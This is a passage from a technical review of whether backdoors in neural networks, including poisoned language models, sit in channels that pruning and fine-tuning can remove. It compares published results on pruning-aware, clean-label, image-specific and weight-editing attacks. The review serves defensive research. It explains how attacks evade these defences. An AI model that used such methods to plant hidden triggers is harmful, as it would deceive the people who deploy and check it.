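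More direct evidence of both mechanisms comes from language models. In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's internal activations as a much larger set of features, only a few of them active at once. They compared each feature in a clean and a poisoned model, with and without the trigger. In the poisoned model, the trigger lowered one feature's activation from 13.0 to zero and raised another's from 28.7 to 52.9. Both features were also active on clean text in the clean model, so the backdoor had altered features already in use.

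Zeng and colleagues then sorted the 60 features that contributed most to each of six backdoors in a model that classifies news articles. Three of these attacks changed the labels of the poisoned examples, as the 2018 attacks did. The other three were clean-label attacks, which add the trigger only to examples that already belong to the target class. The table shows the combined feature counts for each group of three.

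| Type of feature | Labels changed | Labels kept |
|---|---|---|
| Active mainly when the poisoned model sees the trigger | 91 | 38 |
| Normally active, silenced by the trigger | 42 | 33 |
| Mixed | 32 | 74 |
| Changed by poisoned training even without the trigger | 15 | 35 |

When the attacker changed the labels, about half of the leading features responded mainly to the trigger, which fits the separation claim fairly well. Nearly a quarter were normal features that the trigger silenced. When the attacker kept the labels, mixed features were the largest group. That count probably overstates the sharing, because "mixed" includes every feature that didn't fit another type.

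Features don't correspond one-to-one with channels. Individual neurons tend to mix several features, which is why researchers use sparse autoencoders to separate them. A feature that responds only to the trigger may therefore depend on neurons that clean inputs also use, and pruning those neurons would damage both the backdoor and the network's performance on clean inputs.

### What the attack refutes and what it leaves standing

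Liu and colleagues conclude from the pruning-aware attack that clean and triggered inputs don't have to activate different parts of a network, "at least for the attacks we experimented with". Three working counterexamples are enough to refute separation as a general rule, but they don't establish how often a backdoor can share channels with clean inputs.

The claim that backdoors are concentrated in a small share of channels still holds, and in one respect the evidence for it is stronger. The pruning curves for the ordinary attacks showed only that 46 to 82 channels in a 256-channel layer were enough to run the backdoor. In the pruning-aware traffic-sign network, all but about eight channels were silent on both clean and triggered signs. The silent channels couldn't have contributed to the misclassification, so at most about eight channels in that layer carried the backdoor.

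But the same eight channels also distinguished stop signs from speed-limit signs, so the backdoor was no more concentrated than the normal task. The attacker had also forced both into a small number of channels. The result shows that a backdoor can fit into a few channels, but not whether it would use more if they were available. It also doesn't show how many channels carry the backdoor in earlier layers.

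These networks are real examples of a backdoor concentrated in a few channels that clean inputs also use, so pruning failed even though there were few channels to remove. Liu and colleagues responded to the attack by adding fine-tuning, which changes the weights of shared channels because clean inputs activate them.

### What a built counterexample says about ordinary backdoors

An ordinary poisoned network has idle channels available while it learns the backdoor, but the pruning-aware attack removes them. The attack therefore doesn't show where a backdoor forms when it could use either kind of channel. Pruning removed the ordinary face backdoor and weakened the other two, which is still evidence that those networks had channels that carried the backdoor and that clean inputs hardly used. However, since a backdoor can work without this separation, the separation must have come from how those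 networks were trained, and the result may not generalise to networks trained differently.

A researcher could test directly whether backdoors tend to form in idle channels by following the pruning-aware procedure but restoring those channels before training on poisoned data. Liu and colleagues report no such experiment, so we have to rely on indirect arguments.

One such argument is that sharing channels hardly hurt performance in the face and speech networks. If a network can learn the backdoor just as well in shared channels, there is no obvious reason to expect training to avoid them. Sharing did hurt performance in the traffic-sign network, but that network also had the fewest channels.

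Training may even favour sharing when an attacker starts from a fully trained clean network. Gradient descent can't update a channel that stays at zero even on triggered inputs, so unless changes in earlier layers activate it, training has to begin with channels that already respond at least slightly to the trigger. Some of those probably respond to clean inputs too. This argument is weaker for a network trained on poisoned data from the start, because its channels aren't yet divided into active and idle ones.

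Measurements on other backdoors suggest partial separation. *TrojanZoo* (2020) compared the k neurons most active on clean inputs with the k most active on triggered inputs, in the layer just before the output, and calculated

neuron-separation ratio = 1 − (neurons in both groups ÷ neurons in either group)

The ratio is 0 if the groups are identical and 1 if they have no neurons in common. It was 0.03 in a network without a backdoor and between 0.54 and 0.65 for six backdoor attacks. If each group had 100 neurons, they would share 63 at a ratio of 0.54 and 52 at a ratio of 0.65. So more than half of the neurons most active on triggered inputs were also among the most active on clean ones.

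Differences between the neurons activated by triggered images and those activated by clean images may overstate how separate the backdoor is. A successful targeted attack makes the network assign a triggered image to the attacker's target class, so the image may activate neurons that clean images of that class normally activate. The two groups of neurons would then differ even if the backdoor had no neurons of its own. However, a triggered image still contains the original picture, so some of the shared neurons may have nothing to do with the backdoor. Comparing triggered images with clean images of the target class would help separate these effects.

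*UNICORN* (2023) tested whether a backdoor depends on the rest of the network's activity. It divided the activations in one layer of a ResNet-18 with a patch backdoor into those that carried the backdoor and those that served clean inputs. It then disturbed the second group using 100 random clean images. The attack still succeeded 95.3% of the time, and the paper concluded that the two groups were disentangled.

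The result supports only half of that conclusion. The backdoor hardly depended on the activations the researchers disturbed, but accuracy on clean inputs may still have depended on the activations that carried the backdoor. To test that, the researchers would have had to disturb those activations and measure clean accuracy. The pruning-aware face network might also have passed the published test, because its backdoor kept working after pruning had removed many of the channels it used for clean faces.

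Overlap also arises when nobody plans it. Veldanda and Garg found it when they retrained the sunglasses backdoor, and *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) reports that language-switching backdoors reuse a language model's existing components. So overlap isn't unique to the deliberately built attack, although that attack's networks are probably an extreme case because nearly everything in them sits in one small group of channels.

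A backdoor can also use channels that respond conspicuously to its trigger and are active on clean inputs. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that 12 common attacks left some channels unusually sensitive to the trigger, while an attack designed to avoid this did not. The paper measured sensitivity with trigger-activated change, a metric Zheng and colleagues introduced. In its original form, it records the size of the change whether the trigger raises or lowers a channel's activation, so a high value can reflect suppression as well as strong activation. It doesn't measure how active the channel is on clean inputs.

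In a ResNet-18 with an ordinary patch backdoor, Xu, Liu and colleagues found that fine-pruning left an attack success rate of 72%, while Wu and Wang's sensitivity-based pruning reduced it to 1% and lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. Evidently, pruning could remove the channels that carried the backdoor with little loss of clean accuracy. Fine-pruning may have missed them because clean inputs kept them active, or because it stopped too early.

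## Does the pattern hold for other triggers and training runs?

Liu and colleagues pruned one network for each attack, so their results could be specific to those training runs. Later researchers have pruned many other backdoored networks without forcing the backdoor into shared channels. Pruning removed some patch backdoors and left others almost untouched. Backdoors with subtler triggers mostly survived, but the explanations for this are largely untested.

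### The sunglasses backdoor with other training settings

In 2020, Veldanda and Garg retrained the sunglasses backdoor with different learning rates, batch sizes, starting weights, optimisers and ways of scaling the pixel values. They looked for and found networks in which clean and triggered inputs did not activate different channels.

Pruning had removed the backdoor completely in 2018, but it failed on one of these networks because clean faces also activated the backdoor channels. Veldanda and Garg plotted each channel's average activation on clean and triggered faces, along with the pruning curves, but they don't give the curves' values in the text.

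*NNoculation* (Veldanda, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up paper from the same group, lists the group's training settings alongside the 2018 settings. Its sunglasses network has the same clean accuracy (97.89%) and attack success rate (99.98%) as the one in Veldanda and Garg's results table, so it is probably the same network.

| Setting | 2018 network | Later network |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | Adam | Adadelta |
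| Learning rate | 0.001 | 1 |
| Pixel values | 0 to 255 | 0 to 1 |
| Batch size | 1,283 | 1,283 |
| Passes through the data | 200 | 200 |

The difference in learning rate is smaller than it looks, because Adadelta scales its own steps and 1 is a normal value for it. The optimiser and the pixel scale could both affect how many channels stay idle. Mehta and colleagues found that the share of inactive channels depends heavily on the optimiser. Large pixel values also produce large weight updates early in training, which can push a channel's values below zero on every image. If the 2018 settings left more channels idle, more were available for the backdoor.

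That is a guess, because three settings changed at once. Veldanda and colleagues trained a new network with the 2018 settings, but they used it to test their own defence, not pruning. The architecture may have changed too. Their table lists a general-purpose design for the face networks and DeepID, the face recogniser from 2018, for a CIFAR-10 network. But those two entries look swapped, and Veldanda and Garg describe their network as the same backdoored network with different hyper-parameters.

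This result is stronger evidence against the separation claim than the pruning-aware attack is, because that attack forced the backdoor to share channels with clean inputs. Veldanda and Garg used the same trigger and removed no channels before training, but the backdoor still ended up in channels that clean faces use.

Separation therefore depends on settings a trainer might choose for unrelated reasons. Even a user who knew the trigger was a pair of sunglasses couldn't predict whether pruning would work.

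The result doesn't show how often this happens. Veldanda and Garg were searching for failures, and they don't report how many networks they trained or how many of those networks pruning repaired. Veldanda and colleagues mention "several" networks in which clean and triggered inputs activated the same neurons. Pruning those neurons lowered clean accuracy so much that retraining couldn't restore it. These findings don't test the concentration claim, because neurons that both kinds of input activate can survive pruning whether they are few or many.

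### Patches and traffic signs

Pruning does work on some patch backdoors in newer networks. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) put a 20 × 20 pixel white square in the corner of 224 × 224 photographs. They trained one ResNet-18 on 200 ImageNet classes and another on the faces of 100 people, then pruned the last convolutional layer. Before pruning, the attack success rate was at least 99.7% in both networks. It fell sharply after they pruned only 20% of the layer.

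In 2018, the same drop had taken 68% to 82% of the layer, but these networks may simply have had fewer idle channels.

The largest set of results on simple triggers, in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), is less favourable. In federated learning, several clients train a shared network on their private data, and a server averages their updates. In this study, one of the ten clients was an attacker. The attacker added a small pattern of pixels to images of one digit, labelled them as another digit, and enlarged its update so that the backdoor would survive the averaging.

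The server had no access to the clients' images, so each client ranked the last convolutional layer's 50 channels by average activation on its own data. The server averaged these rankings and pruned the least active channels first, stopping when test accuracy fell by more than one point between two checks.

Wu and colleagues tried 18 pairs of original and target digits. After pruning, the attack success rate was below 10% in only five of the 18 networks and still at least 97.6% in the other 13. A second method, in which clients voted on which channels to keep, worked in seven of the same networks.

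The two methods sometimes gave opposite results on the same network. In the network whose backdoor made it read a 1 as a 9, each method removed 38 of the 50 channels, but the attack success rate was 99.9% after one and 0.3% after the other. The methods must have removed different sets of channels, and that difference determined whether the backdoor worked. This fits a backdoor concentrated in a few channels, but also one that was spread across many before pruning. Each method had removed three quarters of the layer, so the channels that made the difference could have been the last few that carried the backdoor.

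The table gives the results for all three data sets, using the averaged rankings for the digits. In the CIFAR-10 tests, four of the ten clients were attackers, each planting part of a larger pattern.

| Data set | Networks | Attack success rate below 10% after pruning | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 18 | 5 | 0.9 to 6.6 points |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 9 | 6 | 3.1 to 7.4 points |
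| CIFAR-10 | 9 | 2 | at most 1.3 points |

The counts partly reflect when pruning stopped. In 11 of the 13 failures on digits, pruning had lowered clean accuracy by less than four points, so a user with the 2018 limit could have pruned further. Pruning looks better on clothing, but five of the six successes there lowered clean accuracy by more than five points. The two backdoors that clearly survived, at 94% and 88%, were in networks that had lost only about four points.

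The CIFAR-10 results include the study's best evidence for separation. In four of the nine networks, the attack success rate fell from about 87% to 12% or less, while clean accuracy fell by at most 1.3 points. The backdoors in those networks must have depended on channels that the normal task could do without. The other five networks still had success rates between 60% and 88%, but they had also lost very little accuracy, so their results don't show what further pruning would have done.

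Wu and colleagues think that pruning failed where the backdoor shared neurons with the normal task. As evidence, they point to a network backdoored to classify a 9 as a 0, in which pruning lowered the attack success rate only after it had lowered clean accuracy. Shared neurons would produce that order, but they didn't compare the channels' activations on clean and triggered images.

The channel ranking method could also produce this result. Each client had images of only three of the ten digits, so a channel that responds to a single digit would look idle on most clients' data. Averaging the rankings could place such a channel near the bottom even though the network needs it, and pruning would then damage clean accuracy before it removed the backdoor.

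They also concluded that success depends on which digits the attacker chooses. Their own test of different patterns complicates this. Turning a 9 into a 1 was one of the five successes in the main comparison, after 37 channels were gone. In the test of patterns, the same pair of digits gave these results:

| Pixels in the pattern | Channels pruned (of 50) | Attack success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
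| 1 | 22 | 98.7% |
| 3 | 30 | 100% |
| 5 | 34 | 100% |
| 7 | 30 | 96.9% |
| 9 | 30 | 2.3% |

The digits were the same throughout, so the pattern, the training run or the amount of pruning must also matter. Pruning removed only the backdoor with the largest pattern, whereas one would expect the opposite if bigger triggers needed more channels. But there was only one network per pattern, so this could easily be chance.

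Results on traffic signs also conflict. *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (2019) pruned two types of network that classify German signs. In a DenseNet, pruning reduced the attack success rate to 0% with a small loss of accuracy. In a VGG network, clean accuracy fell below 40% before pruning removed the backdoor. Both backdoors seem to have been ordinary ones, so the architecture or the training run probably caused the difference. However, the paper didn't rank neurons by how dormant they were on clean images, so the VGG result doesn't directly show that dormant-channel pruning fails.

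### Faint and image-specific triggers

Li and colleagues compared their white square with two less visible triggers. One was the same square blended faintly into the photograph, and the other was a layer of noise that varied with the photograph. To make the noise, they trained one network to hide a short piece of text in a photograph and another to read it back. The text stood for the target class and was the same for every photograph.

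Before pruning, both triggers worked on more than 95% of images. The table shows the ImageNet results as Li and colleagues pruned the last convolutional layer.

| Network | Share of layer pruned | Faint square | Image-specific noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 20% | below 10% | above 95% |
| VGG-16 | 60% | below 10% | above 95% |

The two backdoors respond differently to the same amount of pruning, but more pruning might still remove the image-specific one. All three of the 2018 backdoors would also have survived the removal of 60% of a layer, and further pruning disabled or weakened them. For VGG-16, Li and colleagues plot only the attack success rate, so we can't tell how much more a user could have pruned before losing too much clean accuracy.

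In ResNet-18, a trigger's signal could also bypass a pruned channel, because the network adds the output of its last convolutional layer to the output of an earlier one. VGG-16 has no such shortcut, and the image-specific backdoor survived more pruning than the faint-square backdoor there too, so the shortcut can't be the whole explanation.

Li and colleagues suggest that carriers are separate from clean channels "probably because" fixed triggers are simple, so a network needs only a few independent neurons to encode them. A trigger that changes with every image is more complicated, and its carriers may overlap with the channels that clean images use. If they are right, carriers are separate because the backdoor is concentrated in a few channels. They didn't test this explanation by counting carriers or measuring the overlap.

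Another of their experiments counts against it. They added the noise made for one image to a different image. On ImageNet, the attack success rate fell from 99.5% to 23.3%, as one would expect if each image needed its own trigger. On faces, it was still 98.1%. The face network had evidently learned to respond to something that all the triggers shared, much as it would with a fixed pattern. Yet its backdoor resisted pruning as well as the ImageNet one did, with a success rate above 95% after pruning removed 20% of the layer.

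So the resistance probably doesn't come from the trigger changing with each image. It might come from the noise covering the whole picture, while both squares sit in one corner. Pruning a network with a fixed noise pattern across the whole image would help separate these explanations. Veldanda and colleagues provide a little more evidence on image-wide triggers. They confirmed that pruning fails against WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the entire image, on handwritten digits and German traffic signs, but they give no figures.

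The most flexible trigger in these tests lets the attacker choose any target class at the time of the attack. In *Marksman Backdoor*, Doan, Lao and Li (2022) trained a generator that produces faint noise from an image and a target class. They trained it together with the classifier, so each adapted to the other. The attack succeeded on at least 99.7% of attempts on four data sets, even with 10% poisoning. When they pruned dormant neurons, the attack success rate on all four data sets fell considerably less than clean accuracy at every pruning ratio.

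Pruning clearly failed here, but that may not reveal much about where a backdoor sits. Small, carefully chosen changes to an image can fool even a clean network, and Doan and colleagues suspect that their generator learns to make similar changes. If so, part of the attack exploits the features the network uses for clean images, and pruning could remove that part only by removing those features.

Testing the same noise on a clean network would show how large that part is. *Temporal Poisoning*, the study of spiking networks, ran this check on its own triggers. A clean network assigned at most 1.2% of the triggered digits to the attacker's class, so the backdoor training caused nearly all of the attack's success there. Doan and colleagues don't report this check.

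### Poisoned examples with correct labels

In all the attacks above except the one on spiking networks, the poisoned training images had wrong labels. Two papers from July 2026 pruned networks with clean-label backdoors, whose poisoned examples keep their correct labels.

*Temporal Poisoning* used recordings from event cameras, which register changes in brightness at each pixel. Its triggers change only the timing of these events, for example by squeezing them into a short burst. Pruning until clean accuracy had fallen by about four points left the attack success rate unchanged in three of the six settings. In the other three, the rate fell by 12 to 28 points on average, with large differences between training runs. The paper attributes the backdoor's survival to neurons shared with clean examples, because clean-label poison does not directly change the weights.

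This explanation applies just as well to poisoning with wrong labels. That also changes only the training data, and Liu and colleagues could prune away the face backdoor it produced. The difference would have to come from the labels. When the labels are correct, the target class's normal features help the network classify poisoned examples, which might encourage the backdoor to share channels with those features. *Temporal Poisoning* didn't measure the overlap. It also didn't prune a network trained on the same triggers with wrong labels, which would have tested the idea directly.

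Two other features of the experiment could have produced the result. Training started with clean data and added the poison later, so the network already had working features before the trigger appeared. The pruning was also done later in the network than in 2018. In the convolutional networks, it was applied to the first fully connected layer, where the trigger's signal may already have merged with the evidence for the target class. A backdoor could use separate channels in the last convolutional layer and still look inseparable from the normal task one layer later.

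The other paper concerns machine unlearning, in which the owner of a network removes the influence of particular training examples on request. In *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor along with "camouflage" images that kept it from working. The attacker then asked the owner to delete some of the camouflage images. On CIFAR-10, deleting 250 of them raised the attack success rate from 13% to 88%.

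Zhao and colleagues pruned the networks before and after the deletion. After the deletion, the attack success rate stayed high over a wide range of pruning and dropped clearly only when clean accuracy also fell substantially. They conclude that pruning can't remove the backdoor without serious damage, but they don't propose or test shared neurons as an explanation.

However, the unlearning had already lowered the networks' clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93% to 83%, which may have left fewer channels that they could lose without further damage. The triggers were also image-specific noise from a trained generator, like those that survived pruning when the labels were wrong. The correct labels may therefore have had no effect on the result.

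When the network was pruned before the deletion, the attack success rate stayed low throughout. If the camouflage had worked only through channels that are dormant on clean images, pruning them could have released the backdoor, as the deletion did. The low rate suggests that the camouflage also depended on channels in normal use.

### Which results come from pruning alone

Many papers use the name "fine-pruning" for any test of this defence, whether or not they fine-tune the network afterwards, and the difference can change the conclusion. In a 2023 comparison of triggers, Abad and colleagues pruned different shares of each network and then retrained it for a tenth of the original training time. WaNet and an image-specific trigger both ended up with low attack success rates, even when nothing was pruned. Retraining alone had weakened those backdoors, so the results give almost no evidence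 about which channels carried them.

The table shows which tests isolate pruning. "Probably" means that the paper uses the name fine-pruning but describes only removing neurons.

| Study | Pruning without fine-tuning? | Least active on clean inputs removed first? |
|---|---|---|
| Veldanda and Garg, pruning curves | Yes | Yes |
| Wu and colleagues | Yes | Approximately, from clients' rankings |
| *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* | Yes | No |
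| Li and colleagues | Probably | Yes |
| Doan and colleagues | Probably | Yes |
| *Temporal Poisoning* | Yes | Yes, but in a later layer |
| Zhao and colleagues | Probably | Yes |
| Abad and colleagues | No | Not relevant |

The table uses only the curves from Veldanda and Garg's paper, because the scores in its main comparison of defences include fine-tuning. Of these studies, only *Temporal Poisoning* states the 2018 stopping rule, a four-point loss of clean accuracy. The others use a different rule or plot results over a range of pruning levels.

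## What do tests that add fine-tuning show?

Many tests of the 2018 defence fine-tune the pruned network by training it briefly on clean data, then report only the final attack success rate. Liu and colleagues added fine-tuning because pruning alone couldn't remove the pruning-aware backdoors. It strengthens the defence but makes the result harder to interpret, because fine-tuning can disable a backdoor in channels that pruning left in place.

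### Why the two steps reach different carriers

Fine-tuning starts from the weights the attacker supplied and usually takes smaller steps than the original training. Each step changes every weight according to its gradient, which is how fast the loss changes as that weight changes (the loss measures the gap between outputs and labels).

At one position, a filter computes a weighted sum s = w·x + b, and ReLU turns it into the activation a = max(0, s). The next layer multiplies a by a weight v and adds the product to a sum z. If L is the loss, the gradients are

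for w: (∂L/∂a) × x if s is above zero, otherwise 0

for v: (∂L/∂z) × a

If a channel is silent at every position on every clean image, the gradients for its filter's weights and for the next layer's weights on that channel are always zero. Fine-tuning on clean images therefore leaves those weights unchanged, and the trigger can still activate the channel. Liu and colleagues use this argument to explain why fine-tuning alone can fail. Pruning removes these dormant channels. Backdoor carriers that clean inputs activate survive pruning but do have gradients, so in principle pruning followed by fine-tuning can remove or alter every carrier.

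However, the argument implies only that fine-tuning will change the weights of shared carriers. The backdoor could still work afterwards, because clean images contain no trigger and so the loss doesn't penalise a wrong answer on a triggered image.

How much fine-tuning changes the network also depends on how well it already classifies the fine-tuning images. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient for the correct class's score is the predicted probability of that class minus 1. The gradient is −0.01 when that probability is 0.99, and −0.5 when it is 0.5. A network that already fits the images well therefore changes little, whichever channels hold the backdoor.

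Fine-tuning can still affect dormant filters that carry a backdoor. It can change earlier layers, so a dormant filter may receive different inputs afterwards. Many training methods also shrink every weight slightly at each step, even a weight with no gradient.

Liu and colleagues note that an attacker could defeat fine-pruning by supplying weights close to a local minimum of the clean loss where the backdoor is still present. They couldn't rule this out, and suggested adding noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Whether such a minimum exists depends on all the weights together, so a backdoor that survives fine-tuning doesn't have to be in any particular kind of channel.

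### What fine-tuning did to the 2018 backdoors

Liu and colleagues tested fine-tuning and fine-pruning on both the ordinary and the pruning-aware networks.

| Network and attack | Attack success, no defence | After fine-tuning | After fine-pruning | Clean accuracy, no defence | After fine-tuning | After fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face, ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
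| Face, pruning-aware | 99.8% | 0% | 0% | 97.4% | 97.8% | 97.7% |
| Speech, ordinary | 77% | 43.5% | 2% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.8% |
| Speech, pruning-aware | 78% | 52% | 0% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.6% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% | 84.9% | 85.7% | 87.3% |
| Traffic signs, pruning-aware | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% | 82.0% | 87.2% | 87.4% |

Pruning and fine-tuning complement each other most clearly against the ordinary speech attack. The attack's success rate was 77% before either step, 43.5% after fine-tuning alone, 13% after pruning alone and 2% after both. Using both lowered clean accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

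The traffic-sign results fit the gradient argument best. Fine-tuning hardly affected the ordinary backdoor but more than halved the success rate of the pruning-aware one, and clean signs also activate the carriers of the pruning-aware backdoor. But fine-tuning also raised clean accuracy by 5.2 points in the pruning-aware network and by only 0.8 points in the ordinary one. The pruning-aware network had more left to learn, so its weights probably changed more, which could also explain the difference.

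The pruning-aware speech network doesn't fit the argument. Fine-tuning should work better when the backdoor sits in channels that clean inputs also use than when it sits in dormant ones, but it lowered the attack's success rate by 26 points in the pruning-aware speech network and by 33.5 points in the ordinary one. Liu and colleagues say that an attacker who expects fine-tuning should use the ordinary attack, though in their speech results that attacker would do better with the pruning-aware attack.

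Fine-pruning then removed this backdoor, which is also unexpected. According to Liu and colleagues, pruning removes only the decoys, the idle channels that the attacker put back. Because decoys output zero, removing them should have little effect on later fine-tuning. Yet the backdoor's success rate was 52% with the decoys left in and 0% after fine-pruning.

The most likely explanation is that pruning removed the decoys and then some shared channels. That would weaken the backdoor directly. It would also make the network misclassify more clean recordings, so fine-tuning would have to change the remaining weights more to correct the errors. If so, pruning helped partly by damaging the network, and removing other active channels might have worked as well. The paper doesn't report how many channels were removed in this test.

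The face results are the hardest to reconcile with the argument. Pruning had removed the ordinary face backdoor with little loss of clean accuracy, which suggests that the channels carrying it were nearly idle on clean faces. If so, fine-tuning alone should have left the backdoor working, but its success rate fell from 100% to 0% with no loss of clean accuracy. Perhaps clean faces activated these channels just enough for fine-tuning to change them, or changes in other layers stopped the trigger from reaching them. Comparing the channels' weights before and after fine-tuning would help distinguish these explanations.

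The pruning-aware face backdoor's success rate also fell to 0% after fine-tuning. In one face network, pruning could remove the channels that carried the backdoor with little loss of accuracy, while in the other, those channels were among the most active on clean faces. Both networks had a 0% attack success rate after fine-tuning and after fine-pruning, so neither result distinguishes them.

*Temporal Poisoning*, which tested pruning without fine-tuning, predicts that fine-tuning would have restored clean accuracy without removing a backdoor that pruning had failed to isolate. The result for the pruning-aware face network also counts against this prediction, because fine-tuning removed such a backdoor there. Reporting pruning separately was still the right choice for studying where the backdoor sits.

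### Twelve attacks, with and without pruning

Xu, Liu and colleagues ran a larger comparison, testing both defences against 12 common attacks. The table shows their results on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Poisoned images normally made up 5% of the training set.

| Attack | Trigger or method | No defence | After fine-pruning | After fine-tuning alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3 × 3 pixel patch | 100% | 71.71% | 43.96% |
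| Blend | Faint noise over the whole image | 100% | 99.99% | 99.61% |
| WaNet | Slight warping of the image | 99.37% | 4.60% | 0.99% |
| IAD | Different trigger for each image | 97.10% | 1.22% | 2.16% |
| AdvDoor | Noise designed to mislead a classifier | 100% | 98.69% | 68.68% |
| Bpp | Reduced range of colours | 99.93% | 18.89% | 3.40% |
| LC | Patch, with correct labels | 100% | 93.57% | 88.52% |
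| Narcissus | Faint noise, with correct labels | 99.64% | 96.54% | 92.91% |
| Adap-blend | Blended picture, with some correct labels | 99.67% | 95.50% | 98.73% |
| SSDT | Varying trigger that works only on chosen classes | 90.30% | 0.80% | 0.70% |
| DFST | Training that discourages simple trigger features | 100% | 93.84% | 2.07% |
| DFBA | Direct changes to a few weights | 100% | 0.03% | 10.10% |

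The attack success rate was lower with fine-tuning alone in nine of the 12 networks. The difference was about five percentage points or less in five of those nine, but it was 28 points for BadNets, 30 for AdvDoor and 92 for DFST.

The two defences differed in more than pruning, so these results don't show that pruning protected the backdoors. According to the paper, fine-pruning used 5% of the training data (2,500 images) and fine-tuning used 1% (500 images). Fine-tuning alone also lowered clean accuracy by 2.0 points on average, compared with 0.9 for fine-pruning, so it may have changed the networks more.

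DFST shows how much these differences can matter. Pruning doesn't add carriers, so any carriers left in the pruned network were also in the unpruned one, where fine-tuning made them harmless. The gap between 94% and 2% therefore probably comes from how the fine-tuning was done, or from chance, rather than from where the backdoor was.

A low attack success rate after fine-pruning doesn't show that the channels carrying the backdoor were dormant. WaNet's success rate was 4.6% after fine-pruning but 1% after fine-tuning alone, so the 4.6% isn't evidence for separation. Abad and colleagues had also weakened WaNet by retraining alone.

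A high score doesn't show that clean inputs needed the carriers, either. Fine-pruning had missed the Blend and DFST backdoors, but Wu and Wang's sensitivity-based pruning cut their success rates to 0.3% and 3.7%, respectively, and lowered clean accuracy by less than a percentage point in each network. It had also worked on the patch backdoor with little loss of clean accuracy.

Xu, Liu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning methods generally did better than pruning because they can update every neuron, while pruning changes only a few. If that is right, a method's success may depend more on how much of the network it changes than on whether it finds the neurons that carry the backdoor.

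### A backdoor with one carrier in each layer

DFBA is a useful test because the attacker chooses which neurons carry the backdoor. The attack needs no poisoned data or retraining. It changes the weights directly to create a path for the trigger through one neuron in every layer except the output layer. This backdoor is as concentrated as possible, but it isn't evidence that ordinary training produces concentrated backdoors.

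Fine-pruning reduced the backdoor's success rate to 0.03%. This would be expected if the path's neuron in the pruned layer was dormant on clean images, since removing that one neuron breaks the whole path. But fine-tuning alone reduced the rate to 10.10%, about what random answers would give, so pruning may have done nothing that fine-tuning couldn't.

Xu, Liu and colleagues also tried four more elaborate kinds of fine-tuning on the same attack:

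| Method | What it adds to fine-tuning | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| FT-SAM | Shrinks unusually large weights | 5.24% |
| FST | Pushes the network's features away from their original values | 57.62% |
| I-BAU | Trains against changes that mislead the network | 100% |
| BTI-DBF(U) | Trains against a reconstructed trigger | 100% |

Plain fine-tuning nearly removed the path, although the gradient argument predicts that ordinary fine-tuning will leave the path intact if it is silent on clean images. Two methods designed specifically for backdoors had no effect. The attack uses one neuron per layer in every case, but its final success rate ranged from 5% to 100%, depending on the kind of fine-tuning.

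FT-SAM can affect backdoor-carrying channels for a reason unrelated to dormancy. *Enhancing Fine Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness Aware Minimization* (2023), which introduced the method, reports that backdoor-related neurons often have larger weights than others. FT-SAM is designed to shrink those weights.

### Why a simple patch survived both steps

BadNets, the attack most like the sticker on a stop sign, still had a 72% success rate after fine-pruning. The gradient argument suggests that one of the two steps should have disrupted the backdoor, because pruning should have removed any dormant channels that carried it and fine-tuning should have changed any active ones.

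*BackdoorBench*, a benchmark by Wu, Chen and colleagues, suggests one reason fine-tuning might miss active carriers. They fine-tuned two networks with the LC backdoor, one trained with 5% poisoned data and the other with 10%. In the second network, the backdoor weakened much more and the activations it relied on changed more. Before fine-tuning, the first network classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly, and the second only 92%. Wu, Chen and colleagues think the first network already fitted those images so well that fine-tuning barely changed its weights.

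Small gradients could also explain why the patch survived. Xu, Liu and colleagues also used 5% poisoned data, and their fine-tuning images came from the training set, so the network had probably learned to classify nearly all of them. Fine-tuning would then produce only small gradients, even for carriers that clean images strongly activated. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require measuring the network's loss on those images after pruning.

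*BackdoorBench* gives some further evidence that fine-tuning dominates the results. Wu, Chen and colleagues varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 10%. As the share rose, attack success after fine-pruning first increased and then fell sharply, and the curves for plain fine-tuning had a similar shape. They therefore discuss fine-pruning together with the fine-tuning methods. In the 2022 version of the benchmark, they had described fine-pruning as based on the observation that poisoned and clean images have different activation paths, but the similar curves suggest that its results depend heavily on how much fine-tuning on clean images changes the network.

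In *Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”* (2022), Wu, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with five random seeds and found almost the same curves each time for most defences, including fine-pruning.

### How much did fine-pruning prune?

Xu, Liu and colleagues don't give a pruning ratio or the number of channels removed. They used the default settings of the *BackdoorBench* code, which don't fix a ratio. According to the supplement, the code ranks the neurons in the last layer and prunes as many as it can without lowering clean accuracy by more than 10% of its original value. It then fine-tunes the CIFAR-10 networks for 100 passes through the clean data.

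For the BadNets network, which started at 93.1% clean accuracy, this limit would let pruning continue until accuracy fell to 83.8%. The 2018 limit of four points would have stopped it at 89.1%. The published accuracy of 92.4% after fine-pruning doesn't show where pruning stopped, because fine-tuning had recovered some of the accuracy lost to pruning.

According to BackdoorBench's *defense.fp* documentation page, the fine-pruning code has a setting that limits accuracy loss, but it saves the model with the greatest difference between clean accuracy and attack success rate. Choosing a model this way requires triggered images, as does the benchmark's version of Wu and Wang's method.

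How to interpret a surviving backdoor depends on the stopping rule. In the first ten-channel example, the difference is greatest after six removals, when the last carrier has gone, while the 10% limit allows a seventh. In the Blend network, the final success rate was 99.99%. If the code also chose the best point there, then there was probably no good place to stop within the accuracy limit, even when the trigger was used to find one. That would be fairly strong evidence that the carriers weren't among the quietest channels. If the code used only the accuracy limit, pruning might have stopped just before it reached them.

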